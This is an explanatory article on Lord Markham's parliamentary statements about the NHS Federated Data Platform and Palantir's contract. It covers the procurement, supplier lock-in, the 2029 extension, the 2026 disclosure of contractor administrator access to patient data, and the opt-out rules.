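# Lord Markham's defence of the NHS Federated Data Platform and the Palantir contract

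## What is the Federated Data Platform, and what was Lord Markham's part in it?

The NHS Federated Data Platform (FDP) is software that connects data from the separate computer systems of England's National Health Service. NHS England, the public body that oversees the service, announced on 21 November 2023 that a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data analytics firm, would supply it. Hospitals use the platform to fill operating theatres, manage waiting lists and plan discharges. Managers use it to compare and plan services across an area or the whole country.

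The choice of Palantir, which also works for the Ministry of Defence, has drawn objections since before the contract was awarded. Members of both Houses of Parliament asked whether the NHS should trust the company with patient records, whether NHS England had chosen it fairly, and whether the health service could ever do without it. Lord Markham, a Conservative health minister, answered many of those questions in the House of Lords.

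### How the platform works

A hospital scheduler filling a gap in next Tuesday's operating list needs to know who is next on the waiting list, when the theatre is free, which surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses are on shift, and whether a bed will be empty afterwards. Each answer is often in a different computer system. Victoria Atkins, the Health Secretary at the time of the award, said in a written statement that staff spend time every day on the phone and in meetings trying to join the information up (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 21st November 2023*, 2023, a copy of that day's Hansard). The platform is meant to show all of it in one place.

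Lord Markham illustrated the FDP with the example of Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust (a public body that runs hospitals or other NHS services in an area). On 19 December 2023, in an exchange available on Parallel Parliament, he told peers that the trust had brought the contents of ten spreadsheets and records into one place. Strictly, the trust was taking part in a pilot of Foundry, the Palantir product that the NHS already used, and the FDP was still some months from opening.

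Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, described the platform to MPs as an overlay in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He explained that a hospital keeps its existing systems, and when a member of staff asks a question that involves several types of data, the software returns one combined answer without showing the separate systems behind it.

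For that to work, the systems have to use the same definitions and formats. Even dates can be written in several ways, and medical terms vary far more. NHS England therefore commissioned the Canonical Data Model, a standard way of representing such items across the service. Palantir built the platform on Foundry, which adds an "ontology", a set of terms, such as patient and bed, and the relationships between them, such as which patient occupies which bed. Applications then run on top for tasks such as scheduling operating theatres, checking waiting lists and planning discharges. Access depends on a person's role and purpose. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the NHS owns the data model and Palantir keeps the intellectual property in Foundry.

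In June 2023, five months before the award, Markham told peers that the system was "almost like the plumbing" and that they should think of the eventual supplier as a technology provider like Microsoft (Parallel Parliament, *NHS Procurement*, 2023). Plumbing is a fair description of the part that connects one system to another, but it leaves out the ontology and the applications, which are where staff do their work and where much of a supplier's own design is.

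The FDP is also distinct from a patient's medical record, though the two are easy to confuse. Clinicians treating a patient can already consult Shared Care Records, which combine the patient's records and care plans. In November 2022, Markham told peers in a written answer, *NHS: Databases* (2022), that these and the platform would operate separately. He was less precise thirteen months later, when Baroness Bull, a crossbench peer, asked whether information from private treatment returned to a single patient record. He replied that patient records were what the platform was "very good at". NHS England says that hospitals' patient record systems remain the primary clinical record and that the platform draws on them, which is closer to Markham's first answer.

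### Local versions and the national one

The platform is "federated" because NHS England has divided it into separate versions, or "instances". Each hospital trust that joins has its own, as does each integrated care board, the body that plans health services for an area. NHS England also has a national instance. Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the arrangement for MPs to a bank vault with safety deposit boxes. Each organisation has a box, and the vault supplies tools for working on its contents. A trust decides who can access its own instance, and instances can connect with one another and with other data platforms.

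Atkins's statement promised that data from GPs, the family doctors who hold the fullest record of most people's health, would not be part of the national platform. Tang (2023), NHS England's chief data and analytics officer, repeated the promise in a board paper, *Federated Data Platform update*, but added that GPs and their local health system could use the local version of the FDP to share data for co-ordinating care if they already had an agreement to do so. GP records can therefore enter the local version while staying out of the national one.

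Each organisation decides whether to join. The contract provides funding for up to 240 of them. In the Lords debate covered in Westminster Brief's *Palantir*, a minister said on 29 June 2026 that 41 integrated care boards and 171 trusts had signed up. Organisations sign up before they start using the platform regularly.

### The data protection terms

In data protection law, a data controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller is normally the trust for hospital records and the practice for GP records. A data processor, such as Palantir under the FDP contract, handles personal data only on the controller's instructions. Markham told peers several times that the existing controllers would stay in place, and Tang's board paper confirms that the platform left those arrangements unchanged. Markham also said in December 2023 that data stayed "in the ownership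 of the person". A controller's duties don't depend on who owns the data, so the phrase is better read as reassurance than as a statement of law.

Direct care means using a patient's data to treat that patient, as when ward staff check whether someone is fit to go home. If an analyst counts the patients who are fit to go home to work out how many community beds a county will need next winter, that is planning, even if it uses the same records.

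The National Data Opt-Out lets people stop the NHS from using their confidential information for planning and research, with exceptions such as a legal duty to disclose it. It does not apply to direct care. Markham told Steve Brine, the MP who then chaired the Commons health committee, in his letter *NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023) that the opt-out did not cover the Foundry pilots because they supported direct care. A patient who has opted out can therefore still appear on a hospital's waiting list or discharge screen in the FDP.

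In pseudonymised data, codes replace names and other direct identifiers, so an analyst can follow one patient through several hospital visits without learning who the patient is. But someone who holds the key to the codes, or who can match enough details against another source, may be able to identify the patient. The law therefore treats pseudonymised records, unlike truly anonymous ones, as personal data.

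### The contract, its parties and its price

Palantir leads a consortium with two large consultancies, Accenture and PwC; a smaller health care consultancy, Carnall Farrar; and NECS, a support organisation within the NHS. Rival bidders included Oracle and IBM, according to Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023). The official notice, which Contracts Finder (2024) published the following March, lists Palantir Technologies UK as the only supplier.

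NHS England gave a separate contract to IQVIA, an American health data company, for "privacy enhancing technology". Tang described this as a standalone service that finds and protects data and helps audit how people use them. Atkins said that the platform would not go live in any trust or local health system until this technology was in place. NHS England announced both contracts on 21 November 2023 and formally awarded them on 22 November, so both dates appear in sources. In June Markham had told peers to expect an award in September.

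Several prices are in circulation too, and they measure different things:

- £480 million was the ceiling for the procurement. Baroness Hayman of Ullock, speaking for Labour, used it in the June 2023 exchange. Markham, a few minutes earlier, had spoken of "a very large £500 million contract", which is the same sum rounded up.
- £330 million is the forecast for the contract that NHS England actually signed, over its maximum of seven years. Atkins put spending in the first contract year at £25.6 million or more.
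- £182,242,760 is the value in the official notice for the initial term, which runs from 22 November 2023 to 15 February 2027.

NHS England has not committed to spending any of these sums in full. It pays for services as NHS bodies use them, from an agreed price list, which is why, according to the notice, the value could rise from £182 million to £330 million. In April 2026 an MP was still using the larger pre-award figure, describing a contract "approaching £500 million" in the debate in Westminster Brief's *NHS Federated Data Platform*. That is about half as much again as the £330 million forecast when NHS England signed the contract in 2023.

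Sources differ on when the contract's initial term ends. NHS England's explainer says the contract formally began in March 2024 and its first three years end in March 2027, with extensions of two years, one year and one year that could extend it to March 2031. In the Contracts Finder notice, the initial term runs from the award and ends on 15 February 2027. The notice's date is safer to use because the notice is the official record and gives exact days.

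### Markham's office and his statements

Markham became a junior health minister on 22 September 2022 and, according to UK Parliament's record, entered the Lords on 7 October. The government's biography, *Lord Markham CBE*, lists earlier roles as strategy director of ITV, the broadcaster, and deputy leader of Westminster Council. When the OECD introduced him at a forum for health ministers, it listed his responsibilities as NHS buildings, finance, innovation, data, digital and technology. In a debate on 30 November 2023, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 30th November 2023* (2023), he called himself "a bit of a data anorak" and described his attempts to explain statistically why some hospitals outperform others.

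NHS England, not Lord Markham, ran the procurement, and its *Procurement* page attributes the choice of supplier to the assessments of many different individuals. Markham's job was to answer for the programme in Parliament. Until November 2023, he was describing the terms of a contract that nobody had yet signed. In June he said of the winner, "We do not know who they are," while assuring peers that there would be limits on what it could do.

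After the award, Lord Markham spoke briefly and confidently about the platform. In the debate of 30 November, he listed it among the technologies that would bring "big improvements" in tackling waiting lists. On 19 December, he thanked the House for its support "when we were introducing the FDP" and credited members on all sides with its good reception. That was generous, since Labour, Liberal Democrat and crossbench peers had all challenged him over Palantir in June. On 22 November, the day after the contract was announced, a peer had also tabled a written question about a change to NHS England's published advice on opting out.

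Markham left office on 5 July 2024, after the Conservatives lost the general election, and on 1 September he became a shadow minister for science, innovation and technology. He still draws on his time at the health department. In an April 2026 exchange about leaked data from UK Biobank, a large medical research database, he told peers that NHS databanks did not let outside users download data to their own servers (Parallel Parliament, *All 4 Debates between Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Markham*, 2026).

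His main statements as a minister on the FDP and on the NHS's earlier use of Foundry were these:

- 28 November 2022: Markham tells peers that Shared Care Records and the platform will operate separately.
- 31 January 2023: Markham's written answer *NHS: Databases* (2023) says that he expects the dashboards already in Foundry to be interoperable.
- 3 April 2023: Markham's *Palantir: Databases* (2023) states that Palantir has no access to data in NHS England's Foundry system, "identifiable or otherwise". A second answer by Markham under the same title (2023) adds that the company acts only on NHS England's instruction.
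- 11 April 2023: a third *Palantir: Databases* answer by Markham (2023) explains how NHS England chose Palantir for an earlier data platform contract, in December 2020.
- 22 June 2023: he defends the transition contract, which NHS England had just given to Palantir without competition to keep existing services running, in the exchange on Parallel Parliament.
- 30 August 2023: Markham writes to Brine about the pilots, public trust and opting out.
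- 4 December 2023: Markham's *NHS England: Databases* (2023) responds to the question about the altered opt-out advice, and attributes the rewording to feedback from the public and other interested parties.
- 19 December 2023: he tells peers, in the exchange on Parallel Parliament, that data controllers "stay as they are".
- 24 January 2024: Markham's *NHS: Databases* (2024) says that NHS England will publish examples of specifications and code "from time to time".
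- Early 2024: Markham, in *Letter from Lord Markham OPQ on NHS Targets*, reports how many trusts are using the waiting-list and discharge tools.

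## Was Palantir fairly chosen, and could the NHS leave?

On 22 June 2023, while the competition for the FDP was still running, Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, put an urgent question to Lord Markham about a £24 million transition contract. NHS England had just given Palantir the contract without competition. Markham said that its terms were better than those of the previous contract, according to the record on Parallel Parliament. They included a six-month break clause and a right of termination for convenience, which lets a customer end a contract without showing that the supplier has failed.

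He also called it a "compliant and transparent direct award tender process". The phrase is confusing because a direct award is made without a tender. NHS England had used a framework agreement, a list of suppliers and terms that the government's central purchasing body approves in advance. Public bodies can sometimes buy from such a list without a competition.

### The objections of June 2023

Brinton complained that Palantir had received closed contracts like this one since 2020. She also criticised the Procurement Bill, then before Parliament, because ministers had excluded the NHS from its rules and taken powers to write separate ones. She added that two senior NHS staff had moved to Palantir the year before, and that the NHS placed no restrictions on such moves. Markham did not respond to the point about staff.

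Lord Berkeley, a Labour peer, compared the award with the scandal over Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system, and asked what the benefit of avoiding competition was. Lord Fox, another Liberal Democrat, said that NHS England was compounding an earlier award without tender, and asked why the health department was exempting itself from the Bill. Markham said that the exemption came from the NHS's 2019 long-term plan and allowed flexibility.

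The Bill was the weaker part of the peers' case because it was not yet law and could not have governed a contract that NHS England had already awarded. The main FDP competition ran under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, as Markham told Brine that August.

Fox's complaint that one award led to the next is stronger, although the history is mixed. Martin Wrigley, the Liberal Democrat MP who opened a debate on the FDP on 16 April 2026, said that Palantir first installed Foundry for £1 during the pandemic (Parallel Parliament, 2026). NHS England did compare suppliers for the December 2020 contract. Markham explained in a written answer that it had searched G-Cloud, a government catalogue of cloud services, and found 19 companies with possible solutions. Nine met the technical threshold and gave demonstrations, and Palantir scored highest. He would not name the others, citing commercial confidentiality.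 By June 2023 Palantir had been working inside the NHS for about three years.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that the new contract embedded Foundry further. He quoted the Doctors' Association UK, which had warned of a "monopoly lock-in" that would make Palantir a shoe-in for the FDP. "Actually, it is the opposite," Markham replied. Across several answers, his reasoning ran like this:

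1. Hospitals already rely on Foundry, and only the current supplier can keep it running during a changeover.
2. If nobody had arranged that cover, NHS England would fear a gap in service and would have a reason to prefer the current supplier.
3. With the cover in place, a rival has time to install its own system, and the assessors can ignore the risk of interruption.
4. The direct award to Palantir therefore helps Palantir's competitors.

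This is a reasonable argument about interrupted service. A hospital can't stop scheduling operations while a new company sets up, and a rival bidder would have been at a disadvantage if the assessors had counted the risk of interruption against it. Markham also needed the argument because he accepted that competitive tendering "will always be preferable" outside circumstances such as Covid.

But Palantir had other advantages as the incumbent. Its software was already in hospitals, staff knew how to use it, and NHS England was running pilots on it. In his August letter, Markham said that 36 trusts were taking part and 24 were already seeing benefits. He described the pilots as a "test bed" that would help shape the thinking behind the procurement, and said that NHS England had drawn on talks with pilot sites to write the requirements. He also promised that all bidders would be treated equally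 and that the pilots' functions would move to the FDP whoever won. Even so, Palantir had watched NHS staff use its product while NHS England was deciding what to ask for.

The transition contract came too late to bring new companies into the competition, though it could reassure those already in it. Markham told Lord Wallace, a Liberal Democrat who had asked about a British consortium, that the arrangement had "opened up the field to British suppliers" and others around the world. But the tender prospectus, NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023), set 9 February as the deadline for companies' first responses, more than four months before the June exchange. Markham named no British bidder, and the losing bidders that Digital Health named, Oracle and IBM, are both American.

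Lord Davies of Brixton, for Labour, asked about predatory pricing, in which a supplier charges very little to get in and raises its price once the customer depends on it. Markham said that the price had to be right and that there were several criteria. His answer covered the price of a bid, but not what a "sitting tenant" could charge later, which was Davies's concern. The question was fair because Palantir started by charging £1, though that does not prove that the company overcharged afterwards.

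Markham's timetable was fairly accurate. He expected a working platform by April 2024, with the transition contract running until June in case of delay. The award came two months later than he had said, but ministers say the platform opened in March 2024. Hospitals then joined gradually. Two years later, 137 trusts were actively using it, according to Dr Zubir Ahmed, the health minister who replied to Wrigley.

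Nine of the eleven peers who questioned Markham that day pressed him on Palantir, the tendering or the handling of data. The other two were Lord Lansley, a Conservative, who asked a friendly question about innovation, and Lord Alton, who asked about protective equipment stored in China. None of the eleven opposed the idea of a data platform, so Markham had some basis for thanking all sides that December, but only on that point.

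### Could another supplier take over the dashboards?

Each dashboard in Foundry has underlying code and a specification that lists the data it uses and how they fit together. A new supplier with both can rebuild the dashboard, but must rewrite any part that depends on Foundry's own functions. Without either, the supplier must work out what the old system was doing from its results.

Peers asked five written questions about this between January 2023 and March 2024. In his first answer, on interoperability, Markham also said that NHS England would decide which dashboards to move to the FDP and which to retire. On 27 February 2023, he promised to place specifications in the Library of the House "when they are available".

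Two weeks later Markham refused, explaining that releasing specifications or code from Foundry would go beyond the details NHS England had given to bidders for its replacement. A public body has good reason not to change the information bidders have halfway through a competition. But his answer also meant that Palantir's rivals were bidding to replace a system without seeing this material. Palantir supplied the software the dashboards ran on, so it was better placed to know how they worked, even where NHS staff had written the code.

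That reason no longer applied once the competition ended. In January 2024 a peer asked again, and Markham promised only occasional examples. He pointed to code already online for statistics on the GP workforce, and to plans to publish the structure of the Canonical Data Model. In March a peer asked only for the exportable code for two dashboards, one on ambulances and one on Covid. Markham largely repeated his January answer, added that the programme was working out principles for publishing code, and gave no date. The data model would give a new supplier the terms the NHS uses for its data, but it would not include the code for each dashboard.

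Whether the NHS could leave also depends partly on who owns the code. In July 2025 Karin Smyth, a Labour health minister, stated that all products and outputs generated in the platform with NHS funding were the NHS's intellectual property. In April 2026 Ahmed told MPs that the products were the NHS's intellectual property and that it could move them to other providers. Wrigley, who had brought an unredacted copy of the contract to the debate, disagreed. He said that all specially written software belonged to Palantir, including the software that collects data from each trust's systems, and that the NHS was paying for a subscription that would leave it with nothing.

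They may have been talking partly about different things, since a waiting-list screen could belong to the NHS while the connections beneath it belonged to Palantir. Outsiders have found this hard to check. Samantha Niblett, a Labour MP, told the same debate that 417 of the contract's 586 pages were blank when it was first published. Even if the ministers are right, the products the NHS owns run on software it rents.

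### Objections to Palantir itself

When peers raised doubts about Palantir as a company, Markham answered by pointing to the limits on what any supplier could do with NHS data. Many critics thought this did not address their objection to the company itself. In the April 2026 debate, MPs objected to Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains and deports migrants, and to its partnership with Israel's defence ministry, formed in January 2024. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, quoted Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, telling investors that the company was there to "scare our enemies and on occasion kill them". Others cited Peter Thiel, the company's co-founder and chair, who has written that he no longer believes freedom and democracy are compatible and has called British affection for the NHS a form of Stockholm syndrome.

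Some MPs also objected to Palantir's lobbying. A motion signed by 38 MPs, recorded in UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS* (2026), cited reports that Lord Mandelson, the former Labour minister, had helped the company win government contracts. The signatories wanted ministers to publish their correspondence with Palantir, Mandelson and Global Counsel, the lobbying firm he co-founded. Ministers have good reason to publish it, but in April the MPs offered no evidence that lobbying had changed the scores in the FDP competition.

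Ahmed told them that ministers were "no fan of their politics". He said the contract kept the NHS in control and that nobody could lawfully use the platform for immigration enforcement. In June his successor, Preet Kaur Gill, told the Health and Social Care Committee that the NHS could not base procurement on political preference (McDonald, 2026, *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir*). On 29 June a minister in the Lords similarly argued that departments award contracts only when a supplier meets the requirements and there are no legal grounds to exclude it.

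NHS England says it tested bidders' financial stability, commercial compliance, technical capability, information governance, data security and social value at every stage of the competition. It does not list a bidder's other customers or its owners' opinions among the criteria. Ahmed said the assessors found Palantir's bid significantly better than its competitors', though he gave no scores.

These replies deal with whether NHS England could have rejected Palantir for its politics. They deal less well with a worry that Rachael Maskell, a Labour MP and former NHS clinician, raised in April. She feared that patients from minority groups might keep information from their doctors because of what a future government could do with it. That would damage care even if every safeguard worked, and would be a reason to choose another supplier whatever one thought of Thiel. Dr Neil Shastri-Hurst, for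 the Conservatives, did not think Palantir's work for other governments was enough to exclude it. He was more concerned about dependence on the company, and asked how easily the NHS could move to another system in practice.

### The decision to stay until 2029

Ahmed replied that it was "unequivocally" possible to remove a company such as Palantir, but that it would take time and planning, and that only a few companies could do the work at the scale required. The health department was more guarded in its written answer, *Palantir: Public Sector* (2026), saying that another supplier could "in principle" provide equivalent functions.

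Two committees of MPs wanted the government to try to leave the contract. On 3 June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Palantir's growing presence in the public sector an unacceptable point of weakness, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS* quotes the committee's recommendation that the government use the FDP's break clause in February 2027 and find an in-house or British replacement. James Murray, then Health Secretary, said the contract was already under review.

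The Health and Social Care Committee then wrote to Gill on 9 July, urging the government to leave the contract at the break. Its MPs cited disputed evidence of benefits and mistrust among patients and doctors. They asked whether Gill had received advice on having a successor in place by March, and who would own the products developed under the contract (Hoeksma, 2026, *Pressure mounts from MPs on Palantir's role in the NHS*). On 8 July, Sir Jim Mackey, the NHS's chief executive, had told the committee that an independent assessment of the platform was desirable but could not be finished before the contract review. The department's most senior official, Sam Brown, had to stay out of the decision because she had worked for Carnall Farrar, one of Palantir's partners in the consortium.

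Tom Bartlett, who once led work on the FDP at NHS England, disagreed in Computer Weekly's *MPs call on NHS to scrap Palantir and its Federated Data Platform*, saying that no alternative could be ready by the break and that the committee had not looked into this. He also objected that the MPs had let a leading opponent of Palantir join them on the panel. Hoeksma warned of a legal dispute like the one that followed when the NHS ended an IT contract with Fujitsu in 2008, which lasted ten years and cost the government £700 million. He added that Palantir's other customers had found it hard to leave because the company places its own engineers with clients and tailors its software heavily.

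In early November the Financial Times reported that the review had found it too disruptive to replace Palantir within four months (Novara Media, *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years*, 2026). Foxglove, a campaign group that has opposed Palantir's NHS work since 2020, called that reason nonsense. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) cites a schedule in the contract that requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If Foxglove has read it correctly, ending the contract would have given the NHS about as long to change suppliers as extending it for two years. However, that support might not cover new hospitals or products, so the two options were not identical.

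The government was also partly responsible for the shortage of time, since the break clause had been in the contract from the start. Markham had argued in 2023 that paying Palantir to guarantee continuity would stop the need for continuity from favouring the company, but three years later continuity was the reported argument for keeping it.

James Frith, a health minister, announced on 16 November that the contract would continue until 2029 and that a new competition would begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". He said that the NHS must avoid depending too much on any one technology, and that the tender would favour open standards and leave more room for British firms, though foreign firms could also bid. He did not say whether Palantir could bid.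 The company welcomed the news and promised to invest more in the UK.

Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated an end date of March 2029 and said the transition would begin in January. Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026) called the announcement a possible "big step forward" but said the extension looked disturbingly like the lock-in Foxglove had warned about. It also quoted an email in which Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs the company would use the two years to position itself for future contracts.

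The timetable gives Foxglove some grounds for worry. An 18-month competition that starts in July 2027 would end in January 2029, two months before the contract does, and one that starts in December 2027 would end in June 2029, after the contract has ended. Unless the 18 months include moving the data and services, the NHS will have little or no time for that work, and the contract still has two optional one-year extensions. Under NHS planning guidance, cited in a ministerial answer of April 2026, every provider and integrated care board is also expected to be on the platform and using its core products by 2028/29, so the last hospitals would be adopting Palantir's software in the year its contract is due to end.

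## What did he promise about patient data, and did it hold?

Peers who questioned Lord Markham about the Palantir contract also wanted to know what the company could do with patients' records. He gave them four assurances:

- The supplier cannot see patient data. Palantir "does not have access to data, identifiable or otherwise" (3 April 2023).
- The NHS stays in control. "The data controller will remain in place for each individual institution" (22 June 2023).
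- The data are for the NHS alone. The winning company could use them "only in an NHS context" (22 June 2023).
- Patients' opt-outs count. The National Data Opt-Out "would be respected for any relevant uses of data" (4 December 2023).

A promise about access to patient data can be broken while promises about control and ownership are kept. Suppose a Palantir engineer opens a patient's record to find out why a waiting-list screen has stopped working. The engineer has access to the record, but the hospital still controls it because the hospital decides how it is used. Palantir doesn't own the record and has no permission to copy it for another product. Ministers have sometimes answered questions about access with statements about control or ownership, which are easier to defend.

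### What Markham said about access

In March 2023 a peer asked which patient data Palantir could access through Faster Data Flows, a Foundry system that NHS England had told hospitals to use. Markham replied on 3 April that it could access none, and that only NHS organisations had access. In a second answer that day, he repeated this but added that Palantir followed NHS England's instructions "when processing data". Both statements can be true, since software can sort a waiting list without anyone at the company that makes it reading the names. Whether Palantir can see patient data depends on whether any of its staff have accounts that can open the records.

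On 22 June Baroness Boycott, a crossbench peer, asked whether he was absolutely confident that NHS data would be safe with an American company. He said yes and, according to the record on Parallel Parliament, told her there were "no circumstances" in which Palantir, or any other winner of the FDP contract, would have access to individuals' data. The April answers had described a system already in use, but this was a prediction about a contract that nobody had signed, and it made no exception, even for repairs.

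By 30 August Markham had added an exception. He told Steve Brine in a letter that the supplier would not be able to access the data "except in the carefully controlled circumstances of system maintenance". He also pointed out that many IT suppliers already handled confidential patient information for the NHS. The letter was his most accurate statement on access, but he did not present it as a correction of what he had told Boycott.

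### The administrator role

The exception became important in 2026 because of the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT), a separate instance within the FDP where NHS England collects records from hospitals and other bodies and prepares them for analysis. NHS England manages more than 400 national data collections through more than 25 systems, and wants the NDIT to replace many of those systems, according to its *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025).

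A hospital sends in a file, and the software checks it for errors and matches the patients to a national index. The records identify patients until privacy software replaces the identifiers with codes. The coded records then go to the national instance, where analysts use them. The NDIT holds only a few data sets so far, including those on cancer waiting times and on virtual wards, which look after people at home.

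A data protection impact assessment sets out how an organisation will use personal data, who will have access and what could go wrong. Under the NDIT's assessment, which NHS England approved in July 2025, only NHS England staff with a genuine need could access directly identifiable data. None of the 15 risks it listed mentioned suppliers' staff.

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on an internal briefing note that a senior NHS data official had written in April (*NHS to grant Palantir contractors ‘unlimited access’ to patient data*). NHS England had agreed to create an administrator role that "permits unlimited access to non-NHSE staff" within the NDIT. Until then, the newspaper reported, anyone working in it had to apply for access to specific data sets. Outside workers had asked for broader access because they found the separate applications "too inconvenient". The official warned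 that the change could damage public confidence, and recommended a cap on the number of outside administrators, time limits and regular reviews.

An MP asked when contractors first received such access. Preet Kaur Gill, the health minister, answered on 1 June that the arrangements were "not a new development", but gave no date. Perhaps a few supplier staff had broad access from the start and the April decision made it official, but without a date that is a guess. Gill also said that impact assessments, including the NDIT's, had consistently governed the access, which is hard to reconcile with an assessment that described access by NHS England staff only.

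Two days later Dr Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, said her office had not known about the contractors' access. Byrne advises the health service on its use of patient data and has no enforcement powers. Her office and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had reviewed the assessment that contained the error.

In its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, NHS England apologised for the error and said that three Palantir engineers had administrator access to support the platform day and night, manage its settings and keep it secure. On 15 June another 33 engineers, from several suppliers, had access to particular projects. Their work included writing code and developing a tool for hospitals to submit data on virtual wards. Five days earlier Baroness Merron, a health minister in the Lords, had put the second group at 22,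 of whom 19 worked for Palantir or its consortium. NHS England says the number varies because access is temporary.

The safeguards are substantial. Administrators from outside NHS England need government security clearance and senior approval, and NHS England must reconfirm their access every three months. A team inspects the logs monthly, and access to the NDIT doesn't give access to other parts of the FDP. NHS England also said it was looking for where it could safely reduce suppliers' access. Martin Wrigley, the Liberal Democrat MP, was not satisfied with the audits. "NHS England are auditing NHS England?" he asked at the Health and Social Care Committee on 16 June. "Correct," said Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data and analytics, who explained that a separate team did the work.

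At the same hearing Gill said she was "very sorry that happened". She argued that the correction changed the assessment's description of who had access, but not who had it. She later said it "was not a mistake; it was a clarification", then called it a mistake in the wording. Bhayat added that the FDP website had been clear on the point since January 2024. Even so, the regulator and the Data Guardian had relied on the assessment to judge the risks, and it was wrong about who could see the records.

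NHS England maintains that suppliers need this access. In another answer on 1 June, Gill mentioned system administration, resilience and support outside office hours. On 28 July the National Data Guardian (2026) noted NHS England's explanation and apology, but said she could not independently verify that the access was necessary. She still strongly supported the programme's aims.

Markham's "no circumstances" promise did not hold. The exception in his August letter holds up better, because the three administrators do roughly what most people would call system maintenance, though it is harder to apply to engineers building a new tool. His April answers were about Foundry in 2023, and the evidence from 2026 does not show who had accounts then. NHS England says engineers do not routinely look at patient data, and neither the Financial Times nor Byrne reported that anyone had misused a record.

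### Who is in control

When Layla Moran, the committee's chair, asked Gill about public distrust of Palantir, Gill replied that the NHS was not transferring ownership of its data. She said people cared about "who owns my data and who is going to use my data". Moran pointed out that Palantir did have access to some of the data.

Markham had given much the same answer in June 2023, when Baroness Hayman of Ullock asked how the government would keep the public's faith in the process. He told her that only the NHS was allowed to use the system and that "no one else can get access".

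The Microsoft comparison is fair about the legal roles, since the customer decides what to put into the software and why. But it is a poor guide to the work itself. Palantir engineers have administrator rights over a store of identifiable records, and other suppliers' engineers write code inside it, which people would not expect from a comparison to Excel or a plumber.

Still, the promise of control has largely held. NHS England created the administrator role, set its conditions and can withdraw it. But when outside staff asked for wider access, NHS England agreed, even though an official had set out the risk to public confidence.

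Hospitals have less control than the phrase "each individual institution" suggests. A trust controls its own instance of the FDP, but NHS England controls the NDIT, where it collects identifiable data, usually under a legal direction from the Health Secretary. Once a trust's records arrive there, NHS England decides who can open them. In *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs, Powell (2026) explains that the NHS removes identifying details when local organisations share data nationally. That is true of the national instance, but NHS England first receives the identifiable version of any data that pass through the NDIT.

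### GP records

Markham told Boycott that the data controller was sometimes the GP and sometimes the hospital. This does protect GP records, because they can enter a local version of the FDP only if the practice has agreed to share them.

The government wanted to go further than it had promised. Early in 2024 an interviewer asked Victoria Atkins, then Health Secretary, whether the platform would link GPs with hospitals. "We want to absolutely bring this together," she said, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, though she accepted that GPs would worry about privacy. On its website, NHS England still ruled out GP data at national level. Pulse noted that GP data might reach a local version through shared care records, which patients can opt out of.

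The subject came up again at the June 2026 hearing. Ben Coleman, a Labour MP, cited emails in the Financial Times in which the chair of a group of London hospital trusts had argued for extending Palantir's work to GP data. Coleman said the contract did not cover this. Gill replied that the NHS controlled the data and decided how to use them. Jen Craft, also Labour, cited a Guardian report that officials had warned the previous Health Secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to encourage the inclusion of GP data locally.

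Greater Manchester has already linked GP records with hospital and social care data, on a system that does not use Palantir's software. Matt Hennessy, its chief data officer, told the committee that earning public trust for this had taken a lot of work, and that the area honours opt-outs. There is no clear sign that the government has broken the promise to keep GP records out of the national platform. The 2025 assessment does not include GP records among its examples of NDIT data, although NHS England warned that the list was incomplete.

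### Use outside the NHS, and deletion

Boycott had also alleged, without giving an example, that Palantir used and sold other customers' data. Later in the exchange, Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat, asked Markham to confirm that the winner would have no right to use NHS data outside the contract, and that if Palantir lost, the NHS would make sure the company's data and access were safely removed. "The answer is yes on both counts," Markham said, adding that no data would remain on Palantir's systems if it lost.

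None of the MPs who questioned Gill three years later produced evidence that Palantir had used patient data for its own purposes. The company told the Financial Times that doing so would be illegal and "technically impossible", because the NHS oversees detailed controls on access. The legal point is sound, but "technically impossible" is too strong for the administrators, whose role lets them reach data sets without asking for each one. Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt told the committee that it "is not enough to rely on intent or goodwill" and that systems have to be designed to prevent misuse.

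"An NHS context" also covers more than many patients might assume. In his August letter, Markham told Brine that the FDP was not for collating data for research by third parties. But NHS England plans to use one part of the FDP, the NDIT, to prepare de-identified data for research and send them to the National Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers can analyse them. NHS England may also link stored records to a list of patients from an outside research body. Each of these uses needs its own approval, and the FDP itself is not a research database.

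Palantir won the contract, so the NHS never had to carry out the deletion Markham promised. The next test of something similar will come when the contract ends in 2029, if another company takes over.

Deleting the records would not erase what Palantir has learned from running the system. Shadbolt said that the company would have learned a great deal of value about how the NHS works and which questions its staff ask of the data. According to Wrigley, the contract gives Palantir all the "know-how". This knowledge is not patient data, so keeping it would not break the promise to Allan, but it could help the company in the next competition.

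### Opting out

In November 2022 a peer asked how patients could refuse secondary uses of their data in the FDP, such as planning and research. Markham replied that any patient could opt out, and that the NHS would separate those patients' data before any secondary use began. A listener could reasonably conclude that opting out would have some effect on the platform.

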